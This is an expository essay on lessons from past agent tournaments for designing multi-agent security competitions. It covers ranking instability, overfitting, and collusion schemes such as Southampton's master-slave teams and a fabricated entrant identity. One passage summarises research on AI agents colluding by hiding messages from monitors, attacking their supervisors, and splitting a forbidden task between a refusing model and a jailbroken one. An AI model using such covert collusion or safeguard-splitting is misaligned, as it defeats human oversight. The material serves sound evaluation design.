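# What past tournaments of autonomous agents teach about running multi-agent security competitions

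## Agent tournaments and what their results can show

An agent tournament is a contest in which teams enter programs, the programs act without human help, and the organisers rank them by score. Since 1980 such programs have played simple games, traded in simulated markets, controlled football-playing robots, negotiated deals and broken into each other's software. A tournament's software, rules and scoring make up its arena, and its entrants make up its field. Most organisers were researchers who hoped to learn something that would hold outside the contest, and some did, but others learned mainly about their own rules.

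In *Multiagent Competitions and Research*, Stone (2003), who has both won and organised such events, distinguishes contests that score each program independently from contests in which the programs interact. In the Loebner competition, for instance, judges rate how human a program's conversation seems, and no entrant affects another's score. A fixed benchmark also scores each program independently, using a list of tasks and a marking scheme. In an agent tournament, an entrant's score depends partly on what the other entrants do.

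### A ranking belongs to its field

An agent can go from first place to last in a tournament when only its opponents change. For example, ten programs might play rock, paper, scissors, each always making the same move. Each pair meets once, and a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If eight programs play rock, one plays paper and one plays scissors, paper beats eight opponents and loses to one, so it finishes first with 7 points. The rocks finish on 0 and scissors on −7. If eight instead play scissors and one plays rock, the same paper program beats one opponent, loses to eight and finishes last on −7. In general, paper averages r − s points a match, where r is the share of its opponents that play rock and s is the share that play scissors.

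A more sophisticated rating system does not automatically help. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a number and predicts that A beats B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((b − a)/400)), where a and b are their ratings, so a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo rating, so the system predicts even odds for every match even though paper always beats rock. The paper's data include such a cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat a rival program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to these results predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups.

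The same paper notes that anyone can inflate an agent's Elo rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats. Its remedy, Nash averaging, treats the results table as a game in which two imaginary players each pick an agent and the pair's win rate decides the payoff. Each agent's weight is its share of the equilibrium mix, which no other choice can beat. Copies of an agent split its weight, so adding more does not change the result. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of simulated football, used the method to pick test opponents from ten candidate teams. Only three received any weight, and those three did not line up neatly from best to worst. Nash averaging still cannot account for a strategy that nobody entered.

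Billings (1999), in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, thought the exact make-up of the field mattered little in practice. He was running a contest for programs that play 1,000 rounds of rock, paper, scissors per match, and told sceptics on an internet forum that a strong program would beat a large field of weaker ones regardless. One of them, David desJardins, asked why, in that case, he had seeded the field with weak programs.

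Both seem to have had a point. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) reran 43 bots from that contest and its successor. Greenberg, which won the second contest, averaged 288 points a match and lost no more than about 4 points to any bot. Iocaine Powder, which won the first, averaged 255 and lost at most 5. These programs were better at predicting opponents. But the organiser had supplied 18 of the 43 bots, including one that always played rock, and much of the winners' margin came from opponents that predictable. Against purely random players, any bot, including Greenberg, would average zero.

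### Formats

In a round robin, every entrant plays every other. This gives the fullest table of results, but if the size of each win counts, it also rewards entrants for beating weak opponents by large margins. A knockout eliminates the loser of each match. It needs far fewer matches, but the result can depend heavily on the draw. With one rock, one paper and one scissors, for example, whichever entrant sits out the opening match always wins the final. RoboCup, the robot football championship that began in 1997, plays round robins followed by an elimination stage. Billings scored the same programs twice, once in a round robin that counted margins and once by repeatedly removing the lowest finishers, so a program could win the second event by beating every strong rival narrowly.

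In an attack-and-defence contest, each entrant guards a system while trying to break everyone else's. A continuous leaderboard has no end date. RPSContest's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes one where an automated system keeps running matches and ranks programs by average win ratio, with more weight on recent matches. Random players there win about half their matches and rank near the middle, while the leaders win 80 to 90%. This format also gives entrants unlimited chances to tune their programs against those currently on the board.

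The number of players in a match also affects how stable the results are. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote and revised programs that competed against each other in 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds. One of the six arenas was Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share one computer memory and each tries to crash the others. When the number of players rose from two to six, the share of rounds in which the lead changed hands rose from 18% to 48%, and the winner's share of the points fell from 78% to 29%. An organiser who puts many agents into one match therefore needs more matches to produce a reliable ranking.

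### How to win without the skill

Some entrants win tournaments without the ability the organisers set out to measure, for example by exploiting an arena quirk, which is a feature of the arena that has no counterpart in the situation it represents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a case from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One team bred its player by simulated evolution, and the player evolved to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their internal model of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. Nobody had planned this strategy; it emerged because the evolutionary search kept whatever won. Crashing the opponent counts as a quirk here because the contest was about playing tic-tac-toe, whereas in Core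 War it is the goal of the game.

Entrants can also collude, with programs that should be competing helping to raise one another's scores or lower a rival's. The easiest partners to recruit are sock puppets, entries that look independent but that one team controls (security researchers call this a Sybil attack). Billings allowed people to enter two programs only if one did not lose heavily to the other "in order to stack the results", and reserved the right to score such a match as a tie. Two sock puppets would have changed the winner in the field that Lanctot and colleagues reran. If each had lost all 1,000 rounds to Iocaine Powder and played at random against everyone else, Iocaine Powder's average would have risen from 255 to about 288, while Greenberg's would have dropped from 288 to about 275.

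The third route is overfitting, which needs no cheating. It means tuning an entry so closely to one arena or field that its success does not carry over. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite Core War programs repeatedly, keeping the versions that did best against a given opponent. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any single specialist beat only about 28%. When each new program had to face all the earlier winners at once, the programs became steadily better against human-written opponents they had never met. A varied and growing field therefore gives some protection against overfitting, though entrants will still tune their programs to its gaps.

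Organisers have mostly dealt with quirks and collusion through a general rule against unsporting play. Stone prefers such a rule to a long list of specific prohibitions, because a list invites people to look for gaps. Billings applied his rule when Tim Dierks submitted a program that worked out the state of the random-number generator and so beat the random player in every round. Billings congratulated him, named him winner of an unofficial class and kept the program out of the real event. This approach is sensible for a research contest about prediction but much less suitable for one about security, because real attackers have no reason to respect the spirit of the competition.

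### What security adds

In a security contest, an attacker tries to make the entrant fail and changes tactics when the entrant improves. Organisers can supply the same attacks for every entrant (reference attacks), which makes scores comparable, but these attacks don't adapt. Alternatively, they can let competitors write attacks during the contest (entrant attacks), which is more realistic but makes every defender's score depend on which attackers took part.

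The average score also stops being the best measure of an agent. Among the rock, paper, scissors bots, Phasenbott averaged 232 points a match and Biopic 196, but one opponent beat Phasenbott by 112 points, while no opponent beat Biopic by more than 37. Lanctot and colleagues subtract this worst loss from the average score, using it as a rough measure of exploitability (how much a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it). By that calculation, Biopic ranks third and Phasenbott seventh. The worst case deserves even more weight for an agent that holds a bank card, because an attacker who finds the one message that empties the account will send it again.

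But worst-case scoring alone rewards agents that do nothing useful. The random player is almost impossible to exploit, yet its average score is zero. Similarly, an agent that ignores every message and never spends money is perfectly secure but useless. A security tournament has to score how well agents do their job as well as how well they resist attack, and how it balances the two will decide what kind of agent wins.

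*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines multi-agent security as the study of threats that arise or grow through interaction between AI agents, whether they communicate directly or act on a shared environment. Two agents may collude while being monitored by hiding messages in ordinary-looking sentences. In a swarm attack, many agents overwhelm a target together, or each collects a piece of information that is harmless until combined with the others. In a cascade attack, a fault spreads from one compromised agent to its neighbours, like a computer worm. Agents may also free-ride on others' work or attack the agents that supervise them, and a system can slide into damaging behaviour without an outside attacker.

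The best-measured case in Schroeder de Witt's survey is an attack he calls heterogeneous, which splits a forbidden job between models. The experimenters paired Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but refused harmful requests, with a weaker model that would comply, a version of Llama 2 70B with its safeguards broken. Each model alone produced the vulnerable code they wanted less than 3% of the time, but together the two succeeded 43% of the time, so testing either one alone would have missed the danger. Those models date from 2024 or before, and Schroeder de Witt calls his list incomplete, so the survey is more useful as a list of things to test for than as a guide to how often they happen. He also describes a trade-off that any arena will face: an agent that treats every partner as a possible traitor ends up cooperating with nobody.

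This matters more now because language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and talks to others, have started to handle other people's money. Mastercard's chief executive announced the first purchase by an AI agent on the company's network in October 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). In June 2026 Visa said it would build its payment services into OpenAI's products. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that the companies gave no launch date and that an earlier push to put agent checkout into ChatGPT had already shrunk. Visa admits that agent shopping has yet to reach its potential. Still, *Visa Rolls Out AI Agent Shopping Infrastructure Globally*, by yyctrader, reports that 53% of the US business leaders in a Visa survey would let AI agents negotiate prices or terms directly with other AI agents. Visa sells the service, so the figure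 is better evidence of interest than of practice. On the Mastercard side, *Inside agentic commerce* (Reiskind, McWaters and Vale, 2026) names intent, fraud prevention and accountability as problems the industry is still working on.

### Four tests of transfer

A tournament result transfers if it still holds when the entrants, the rules or the setting change, and most importantly if it holds outside the tournament. Winning is poor evidence that a result will transfer. The answers to four questions give better evidence, and a result may do well on only some of them.

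Organisers can test whether a result holds against a different field or under different conditions by replaying the entries in new combinations (the basis of empirical game analysis) or by changing the conditions. *Performance Competitions as Research Infrastructure* (2003) reports tests of the second kind on 30 teams from RoboCup's largest league over three years. The teams were so specialised that they could not cope even with changes that should have helped them. From year to year, their performance improved more than their robustness, although the organisers had named robustness as a key challenge. Rankings of language models also change from game to game. In CodeClash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall and fourth at poker, while GPT-5 mini came second at poker and last of eight at Core War.

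Success in a tournament may not carry over to tasks outside it. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011), in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research*, complain that success in RoboCup's small-size league depended heavily on devices such as the dribble bar, which spins the ball so that it travels with the robot in any direction and has no equivalent in human football. Teams that had invested in such devices also had a say in the rules, so the devices stayed. In the contest that Anderson and colleagues helped to design, a single robot must enter eight different events and its scores are added up. This discourages specialising, because equipment that helps in only one event is a burden in the others. Winning still does not prove that the robot could do anything useful in a kitchen or a warehouse, which only a trial there would show.

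One test of a tournament's result is whether anyone used it afterwards. In *Federal Prize Competitions*, Crawford and Wulkan (2021) counted 814 contests that US federal agencies ran between 2010 and 2020, with about $243 million in prizes. They advise organisers to give promising entries a quick route to a government contract. If a buyer spends more on the winning system than the prize was worth, that is evidence of usefulness that a score cannot provide. But a finding about why cooperation breaks down may change how people think without anyone buying anything, and a buyer may simply want to hire the team.

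Researchers can learn more from a tournament if they can rerun it. Stone warns that team A beating team B does not show that every technique in A is better than its counterpart in B. To find out which technique helped A win, someone has to test A with and without it against the same opponents, so those opponents must still be available. Billings insisted that programs with their own random-number generators use fixed starting values so that the results could be reproduced. Because the bots' code also survived, Lanctot and colleagues could measure weaknesses more than twenty years later that the original league table had not shown. Tournaments of language-model agents are harder to preserve, since many entrants depend on a model that runs on a company's servers, and the company can alter or withdraw it.

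## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments, 1980 to 2005

The best-known agent tournaments are two that Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, ran around 1980 to find out how to play the prisoner's dilemma well. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Axelrod used these payoffs, with your points first:

| | They cooperate | They defect |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
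| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. In the iterated version, the same pair plays many rounds, so a player can punish a defection in a later round. That threat stops working if both players know which round is the last, because nobody can punish a defection in that round and so both should defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

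### Axelrod's two tournaments

For the first tournament, Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the game to submit programs, and he received 14. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, he ran the round robin five times to make the scores more reliable. Programs were ranked by total points, and outscoring an opponent in a match earned no bonus. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each from a match, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

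Anatol Rapoport submitted the simplest entry, tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It finished first with an average of 504 points a match, just ahead of a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi with 500. The random player came last with 276. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), a critique by Amnon (not Anatol) Rapoport, Seale and Colman, gives the full score table.

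Tit for tat won the tournament without winning a match. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it can never get ahead of its opponent or fall more than 5 points behind. For example, it lost 225–230 to Joss's program. Joss's program outscored 12 of its opponents, more than any other entry did, but finished twelfth because it kept winning matches in which both sides scored poorly.

The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never being the first to defect. They scored about 600 against one another, so their order depended mostly on how they did against the rest. Two lower-ranked programs, Downing's and Graaskamp's, affected that order so much that Axelrod called them kingmakers. Tit for tat scored 597 points against each. Davis's program, which finished eighth, scored 307 against Graaskamp's and 194 against Downing's. Spread over 15 matches, those differences come to 46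 points a match, more than the 32-point gap between the averages of tit for tat and Davis's program.

Axelrod then published the scores with his analysis and invited new entries, this time also from readers of computer hobbyist magazines. The second tournament had 63 programs, and tit for tat won again. To keep the last round from being known in advance, Axelrod announced that each round would have a 0.346% chance of ending the match, for a median length of 200 rounds. But he actually drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, worked out that these were 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds (the original article leaves one out).

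Based on the two results, Axelrod advised players not to be envious, meaning not to try to outscore their opponent; to be nice; to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, punishing a defection and then forgiving it; and not to be too clever.

### What publishing the first results did

Axelrod thought the second tournament was the better guide, because its entrants had learned from the first and started "at a much higher level of sophistication". But they also knew that tit for tat had won the first, and Knight and colleagues point out that many of them designed programs to resemble it or to cooperate well with programs like it.

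Tit for tat's second win is weaker confirmation of the first than it looks, because the first result influenced which programs entered the second tournament. The best reply to tit for tat in a long match is to keep cooperating, which earns both programs 3 points a round, so entrants who prepared for it raised its score. In rock, paper, scissors, by contrast, publishing the winner would bring in entries that beat it. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament from the surviving Fortran code, the average program cooperated 75% of the time, and only programs near the bottom of the table cooperated less than half the time.

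Tit for tat's win wasn't mainly luck. Some of the programs make random choices, so Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit for tat, but it tries to break out of long exchanges of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent looks random or hostile. The researchers also tried adding every combination of one to four programs from a library of 209 later ones. Tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time, depending on how many they added.

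Bigger changes did dislodge tit for tat. With all 209 programs added, the highest-ranked of Axelrod's entrants was Borufsen's program, in 16th place. Noise, a small chance that a move is flipped to its opposite, also hurt tit for tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and a second accident can lock them into mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point a round. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of flipping, Borufsen's program finished tenth among the original 63, ahead of tit for tat.

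### How Southampton won in 2004

Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised anniversary versions of the tournament in 2004 and 2005. They added a league with noise and let researchers enter more than one program. One group at the University of Southampton entered 112 of the 223 programs in 2004 and took the first three places in the standard league. Its winning program scored 117,057, and the best program from outside the group scored 100,611. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the group's method.

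The programs could not send each other messages, so they used their opening moves as a password. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) puts the password's length at 5 to 10 moves, and Southampton's own paper gives seven for 2004. Each program used this exchange to select its role. A "slave" that met its "master" cooperated for the rest of the match while the master defected, which earned the master 5 points a round. Slaves cooperated with one another and defected against all other programs, which kept rivals' scores down. The master that won the contest played ordinary tit for tat against outsiders.

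A password should be long enough that outsiders rarely play it by accident, but a longer one uses up more rounds in which the master could be collecting points. In Rogers and colleagues' simulations without noise, about seven moves worked best. With noise, a seven-move password usually fails. If each move has a 10% chance of flipping, two players get through all 14 moves (seven each) without an error only 23% of the time (0.9^14).

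Southampton borrowed error-correcting codes from telecommunications, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. A Hamming code spreads a four-bit message over seven bits, here played as seven moves, and lets the receiver correct any single mistake. With a 10% chance of error per move, the chance of at most one error in seven moves is 0.9^7 + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9^6 = 0.85, so two team members recognize each other 72% of the time. But four bits allow only 16 different messages and the team uses two of them, so an outsider playing random opening moves would pass as a team member one time in eight. For 2005 the group switched to a 15-move code that corrects three errors, which raised the rate of mutual recognition to 89%.

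The group also considered that a rival who learned the master's password could collect the same points from the slaves. But each pair of programs met only once, so a rival had little chance to learn the password. The slaves also stopped cooperating with a supposed fellow slave that didn't behave like one.

### How many slaves it takes

A simplified version of the scheme shows how easily a team can take first place. Suppose k outsiders all play tit for tat, and the team has one master and m slaves. Matches last 200 rounds, no player faces a copy of itself, and the password uses up no rounds. Suppose at first that the master defects on outsiders too.

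When the master meets an outsider, it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, or 204 in all. From each slave it gets 5 × 200 = 1,000. Its total is

204k + 1000m.

An outsider gets 600 points from each of the other k − 1 outsiders. Against the master and each slave it gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each later round, which makes 199. Its total is

600(k − 1) + 199m + 199.

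With ten outsiders, a master with four slaves loses, scoring 6,040 to each outsider's 6,395. Adding a fifth slave lets the master win, with 7,040 to each outsider's 6,594. In general, a master with m slaves beats k outsiders if m is greater than (396k − 401)/801, or roughly one slave for every two outsiders.

Southampton's master was more efficient because it cooperated with outsiders who cooperated. Under the same assumptions, a master that plays tit for tat scores 600k + 1000m and each outsider scores 600k + 199m, so a single slave is enough for the master to win, however many outsiders there are. Real opponents are harder to beat than a field of only tit for tat players, and real passwords can fail. Even so, when Rogers and colleagues put teams into a field of 18 varied opponents with 10% noise, a team of two won 48% of the tournaments and a team of five won 96%.

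The slaves score poorly. If they cooperate with one another, each scores 204k + 600(m − 1). An organiser can use these low scores against the team by replaying the tournament several times and removing the lowest scorer after each round robin. The next table shows the results of doing this with ten outsiders and the earlier master that defects on everyone.

| Slaves left | Master | Each outsider | Each slave |
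|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,040 | 6,594 | 4,440 |
| 4 | 6,040 | 6,395 | 3,840 |
| 3 | 5,040 | 6,196 | 3,240 |
| 2 | 4,040 | 5,997 | 2,640 |
| 1 | 3,040 | 5,798 | 2,040 |
| 0 | 2,040 | 5,599 | – |

The slaves are eliminated first, and the master loses its lead as soon as one of them is gone. Once all the slaves are gone, the master has the lowest score and is eliminated next. A master that plays tit for tat would survive, but it would have no advantage over the other tit-for-tat players.

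This defence depends on the slaves scoring badly, and with noise they may not. Outsiders that rely on reciprocity repeatedly retaliate against accidental defections, while slaves that recognise each other keep cooperating despite the errors. In Rogers and colleagues' field with 10% noise and a team of five, slaves averaged about 2.29 points a round and the best outsider 2.22. Removing the program with the lowest running total therefore eliminated the outsiders, and teams of three or more won every time. Removing the program that scored lowest in the latest round robin alone worked better, cutting the five-member team's wins from 96% to 55%. Rogers and colleagues attribute this to luck, because a single noisy round robin is a poor measure of which program is weakest.

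The defence also fails if a team can replace its slaves. Li and colleagues placed programs on a grid where each one played only its neighbours and the best scorer in a neighbourhood took over the squares around it. Successful masters spread, and each master had a 70% chance of turning into a slave in each generation, so many of the copies became new slaves. Starting from 20% of the grid, these programs drove out tit for tat and each of the other strategies tested. An organiser who removes weak entries but lets a winning team enter more would have the same problem.

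### The Godfather, the clones and the invented student

Wolfgang Slany and Wolfgang Kienreich entered similar teams in the same contests. In their Cosa Nostra team, a "Godfather" collected points from "Hitmen", who defected against everybody else. Their paper *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the Godfather and Hitman kept checking each other's identity during the match. At intervals the Godfather cooperated once as a signature, then used its next two moves to signal the number of rounds until the next check. An outsider that happened to play the right opening would probably fail a later check, and the Hitman would start defecting.

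Slany and Kienreich also submitted an emperor with a clone army, a total of 11,110 programs, which were numbered because the rules required different names. The organisers admitted one clone. This annoyed Slany and Kienreich, who had asked beforehand and thought the answer was encouraging. They calculated that even 100 extra clones would have been enough for the Godfather to win. Each clone would have given the Godfather 1,000 points, raising its score from 96,291 to 196,291, but would have given Southampton's winner only 200, raising its score to 137,057.

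In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. Many more researchers entered teams, and three different teams had programs in the top four of the standard league. The Godfather won that league with 20 Hitmen, and Southampton won the noisy league. The limit stopped anyone from winning by sheer numbers, but teams still beat individual entries.

A limit like this also works only if the organisers know who the entrants are. Slany and Kienreich invented a Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu, and submitted programs under his name that secretly cooperated with the Cosa Nostra team. They gave him a free email account and put deliberate mistakes in his message to make it look authentic. The organisers apparently never noticed, and one of these programs came fifth in the 2005 standard league. Security contests face the same risk whenever organisers can't check who is behind an entry.

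In another 2005 league, the organisers tried to keep teams out by allowing only one program per entrant. APavlov won, 1.2% ahead of OmegaTitForTat, which Slany and Kienreich had entered to play on its own merits. Slany and Kienreich looked for signs of collusion and found two very low-scoring programs that had kept cooperating with APavlov while it defected, exactly as slaves do. But the same two programs had also cooperated with OmegaTitForTat while it defected, and Slany and Kienreich insist that it had no helpers. They concluded that they had probably been wrong about APavlov, and that the pattern was accidental.

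Slany and Kienreich also prove that no general method can always tell whether two programs collude. For any computer program M, one can write a player that first runs M and starts feeding points to its partner only if M finishes. A method that could always tell whether that player colludes could also always tell whether M finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The proof is correct but has little relevance to a real contest, because a match has a fixed number of rounds and an organiser can look at the moves to see whether one program gave its points away. The APavlov case was hard because the organisers could see the moves but not whether anyone had planned them. Regulators would have the same difficulty with language-model agents that keep prices high without being told to.

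### Cheating or a discovery?

Southampton publicly announced that its winning solution let agents "collude, rather than compete with each other" (Lewis, 2004, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*). Slany and Kienreich argue that this can't have been cheating, because the call for entries explicitly allowed cooperating programs. That seems right for the teams that entered openly, but it doesn't justify inventing a student to hide who had sent the programs.

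Commenters on a blog post by Bertram (2004), *Iterated PD*, disagreed about whether the win meant anything. John Quiggin pointed out that Southampton's average score was apparently low and that it "won" only because the ranking rewarded the top places. Another commenter replied that life has plenty of contests like that, and compared the slaves to soldiers who die for the glory of an empire. Patri Friedman thought the comparison failed because soldiers cost a great deal before they die, whereas Southampton's extra entries cost nothing. He was glad that somebody had found the design flaw but didn't think it taught anything about human behaviour.

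Friedman is right that the result is no evidence against reciprocity. Southampton's winning master played tit for tat with outsiders, and it came first because of the slaves. A slave isn't much like a member of a price-fixing cartel, the comparison Slany and Kienreich make, because firms join a cartel for a share of the profits, while a slave program gets nothing and has no interests of its own. It is better to see the team as one entrant with many names. The flaw that Southampton found can also occur outside the prisoner's dilemma. If extra identities are free and only the best score counts, an entrant gains by using most of its identities to support one. Both conditions can hold in a contest between trading agents or in an online marketplace.

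### Which of Axelrod's lessons survived

Rapoport and colleagues tested whether tit for tat's first win depended on the tournament format. They used the original match scores to work out who would have won if the 15 programs had been split into three groups of five and the group winners had met in a final. They did this for all 756,756 possible splits. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program (42% of the time) but won only 11% of these tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and one by Stein and Rapoport won 25%.

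The match scores suggest a reason. Both of those programs beat tit for tat by 600 to 595, which is exactly the result of cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. They could do that because every match had 200 rounds and everyone knew it. Few real relationships have an end date that both sides know from the start, and Axelrod removed the known end point for the second tournament. So the reanalysis is good evidence that format matters but weaker evidence against tit for tat than the 11% suggests. Together, the eight programs that Axelrod classed as nice won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments.

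Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won. Tit for tat dropped to last place, and the new ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking by points (−0.10). In the 2004 contest, matches won and points were negatively correlated (−0.45). But if a match counts only as a win or a loss, two players have nothing to gain from cooperating, so there is no reason to expect advice about cooperation to hold. The scoring rule can therefore decide whether an arena produces cooperative or aggressive agents. The size of the payoffs may matter too. Rapoport and colleagues suspected that tit for tat would lose if a single betrayal could wipe out the gains of a long partnership, but they didn't run that tournament.

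The broadest test is in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, by Glynatsi, Knight and Harper. They drew 11,400 random fields of 3 to 195 players from a pool of 195 strategies. Each field played four tournaments: one with matches of fixed length, one with noise, one where matches ended at random, and one with both noise and random endings. Across about 45,600 tournaments, no strategy did well in all four conditions.

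In the standard condition, researchers had trained ten of the top 15 strategies by computer search. This result calls for some caution because the training used opponents from the same library, so the field was partly familiar. Glynatsi and colleagues found that strategies trained with noise generally held up well in other conditions, while those trained without noise or against only a few opponents did not. Training an agent in a noisier environment than it will face may therefore be an easy way to reduce overfitting.

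Reciprocity is the part of Axelrod's advice that held up best. Winners almost always kept cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation. Forgiving more defections helped when there was noise, and punishing them quickly helped in short matches. Being nice remained good advice for long matches or matches without noise. Strategies that took advantage of others did better in short matches, where opponents had less time to respond, and in very noisy ones, where opponents couldn't tell an attack from an accident.

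The advice against envy held only in part. Winning strategies tended to be a little exploitative, and Glynatsi and colleagues think these strategies took points from weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones. Trying to exploit everybody still failed. Zero-determinant strategies, which are designed to fix the relation between the two players' scores in their own favour, rarely came near the top, probably because two exploiters can't settle into cooperation with each other.

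Glynatsi and colleagues add the advice to adapt to the other players. In most conditions, the winner cooperated about as often as the average player in its tournament. Tit for tat does this automatically by copying its opponents, which may help explain its early success. However, the finding is only a correlation, and a program can't aim for the average without some way to estimate it.

Later results contradicted Axelrod's warning against cleverness. The trained strategies are far more complicated than tit for tat, and so is Borufsen's program, which outlasted it in large and noisy fields. OmegaTitForTat, another complicated strategy, plays tit for tat but keeps two counters, one to detect when the players are stuck taking turns to defect and one to detect when the opponent seems random. In the first case it cooperates twice to break the cycle, and in the second it defects for the rest of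 the match. It came third when Knight and colleagues put all 272 programs into one tournament, more than twenty years after Slany and Kienreich's contests.

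## Trading tournaments, 1990 to 2011

A trading program has to decide what to buy, how much to offer and when, and the right answers change as its rivals act. John Rust, John Miller and Richard Palmer organised the first influential tournament for such programs at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, in 1990 and 1991. Palmer's manual lists Robert Axelrod among the people who commented on the design. The organisers promised to divide $10,000 in prize money in proportion to trading profits.

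### The sniper that won at Santa Fe

The programs traded in a double auction, a market where buyers and sellers both make offers, as on a stock exchange. Each buyer had a private value for every unit it could buy, and each seller had a private cost. A trader's profit was the difference between that value or cost and the price. In each trading step, buyers first posted bids and sellers posted asks. Then only the highest bidder and the lowest asker could trade, by accepting the other's offer. According to a summary archived by CRA, an association of computing researchers, values stayed fixed over several trading periods before changing, so a program could learn from earlier prices.

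Todd Kaplan's program won with a simple rule. It stayed silent while others negotiated, then stepped in when the best bid and the best ask were close together or time was running out. For example, suppose a Kaplan buyer values a unit at 100, other buyers have raised the bid to 78, and sellers have lowered the ask to 80. The program bids 80, which allows it to trade because it is now the highest bidder, and earns 20. If it had bid earlier, it would have helped push the price up.

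*Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) compared all 30 programs and found that, in a wide range of market conditions, this rule of thumb easily beat programs that predicted prices statistically, calculated optimal offers or learned from experience. *What the 2007 TAC Market Design Game Tells Us* (Niu, Cai and colleagues, 2009) attributed the rule's success to patience in exploiting the other strategies.

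Miller, Palmer and Rust report that with a mixed field, prices usually settled near the level at which supply equals demand, and the programs captured nearly 100% of the possible gains from trade. When the organisers replayed the tournament and gave successful programs more copies in each generation, Kaplan's program multiplied and the market became less efficient. A sniper like Kaplan's needs other traders to bring the bid and the ask together. If every program waits for another to make an offer, there are few offers to accept and few prices to learn from.

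Kaplan's win is therefore good evidence of how the strategy performs in a mixed field, but it doesn't support having every trader in a market use it. The finding that simple traders can beat sophisticated ones has held up better. In *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, Cliff ran more than 3.4 million simulated sessions in which supply and demand kept shifting. Simpler strategies routinely beat the one that researchers then considered the best.

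### Hotel rooms at the last minute

The Santa Fe tournament inspired the Trading Agent Competition (TAC), which researchers at the University of Michigan and North Carolina State University started in 2000. In its first game, eight programs acted as travel agents, each with eight clients who wanted a trip of up to five days. According to *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues, 2002), an agent had to buy flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets in 28 auctions that ran at the same time and lasted 12 minutes. Its score was the value of its clients' trips minus what it spent.

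A complete trip was worth 1,000 points, minus 100 for each day by which the arrival or departure missed the client's wishes, plus bonuses for the better hotel and for entertainment. A trip with flights but no hotel room was worth nothing. In an example from Stone, one client wanted to stay from day 1 to day 3 and valued the better hotel at 125 points and alligator wrestling at 113. The agent booked one night at that hotel instead of two, along with a wrestling ticket, so the trip was worth 1,000 − 100 + 125 + 113 = 1,138.

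Hotel rooms were the hardest goods to bid for. Each hotel had 16 rooms a night, which went to the 16 highest bids, and every room sold at the price of the lowest winning bid. In 2000 these auctions all closed at the end of the game, so agents waited until the last moments to bid seriously. By then many had already bought flights, and missing one room could ruin a whole trip. Some therefore bid the value of the whole trip for a single room, and prices rose sharply. According to Stone, 14% of agents used a high-bidding strategy in the qualifying round and 58% used it in the finals.

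The organisers had expected late bidding, so the 2000 rules tried to make waiting risky by allowing a hotel auction to close early after a random period without bids. Agents prevented early closing by raising their bids by the smallest allowed amount at regular intervals. For 2001 the organisers closed one randomly chosen hotel auction every minute from the fourth minute to the eleventh. Since any auction might be the next to close, agents had to keep real bids in all of them.

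Waiting had also been free for flights in 2000, because prices were as likely to fall as to rise. In 2001 the organisers made them drift upwards. Every 30 to 40 seconds, each price changed by a random amount between −10 and x(t), where

x(t) = 10 + (x_a − 10) × t/720.

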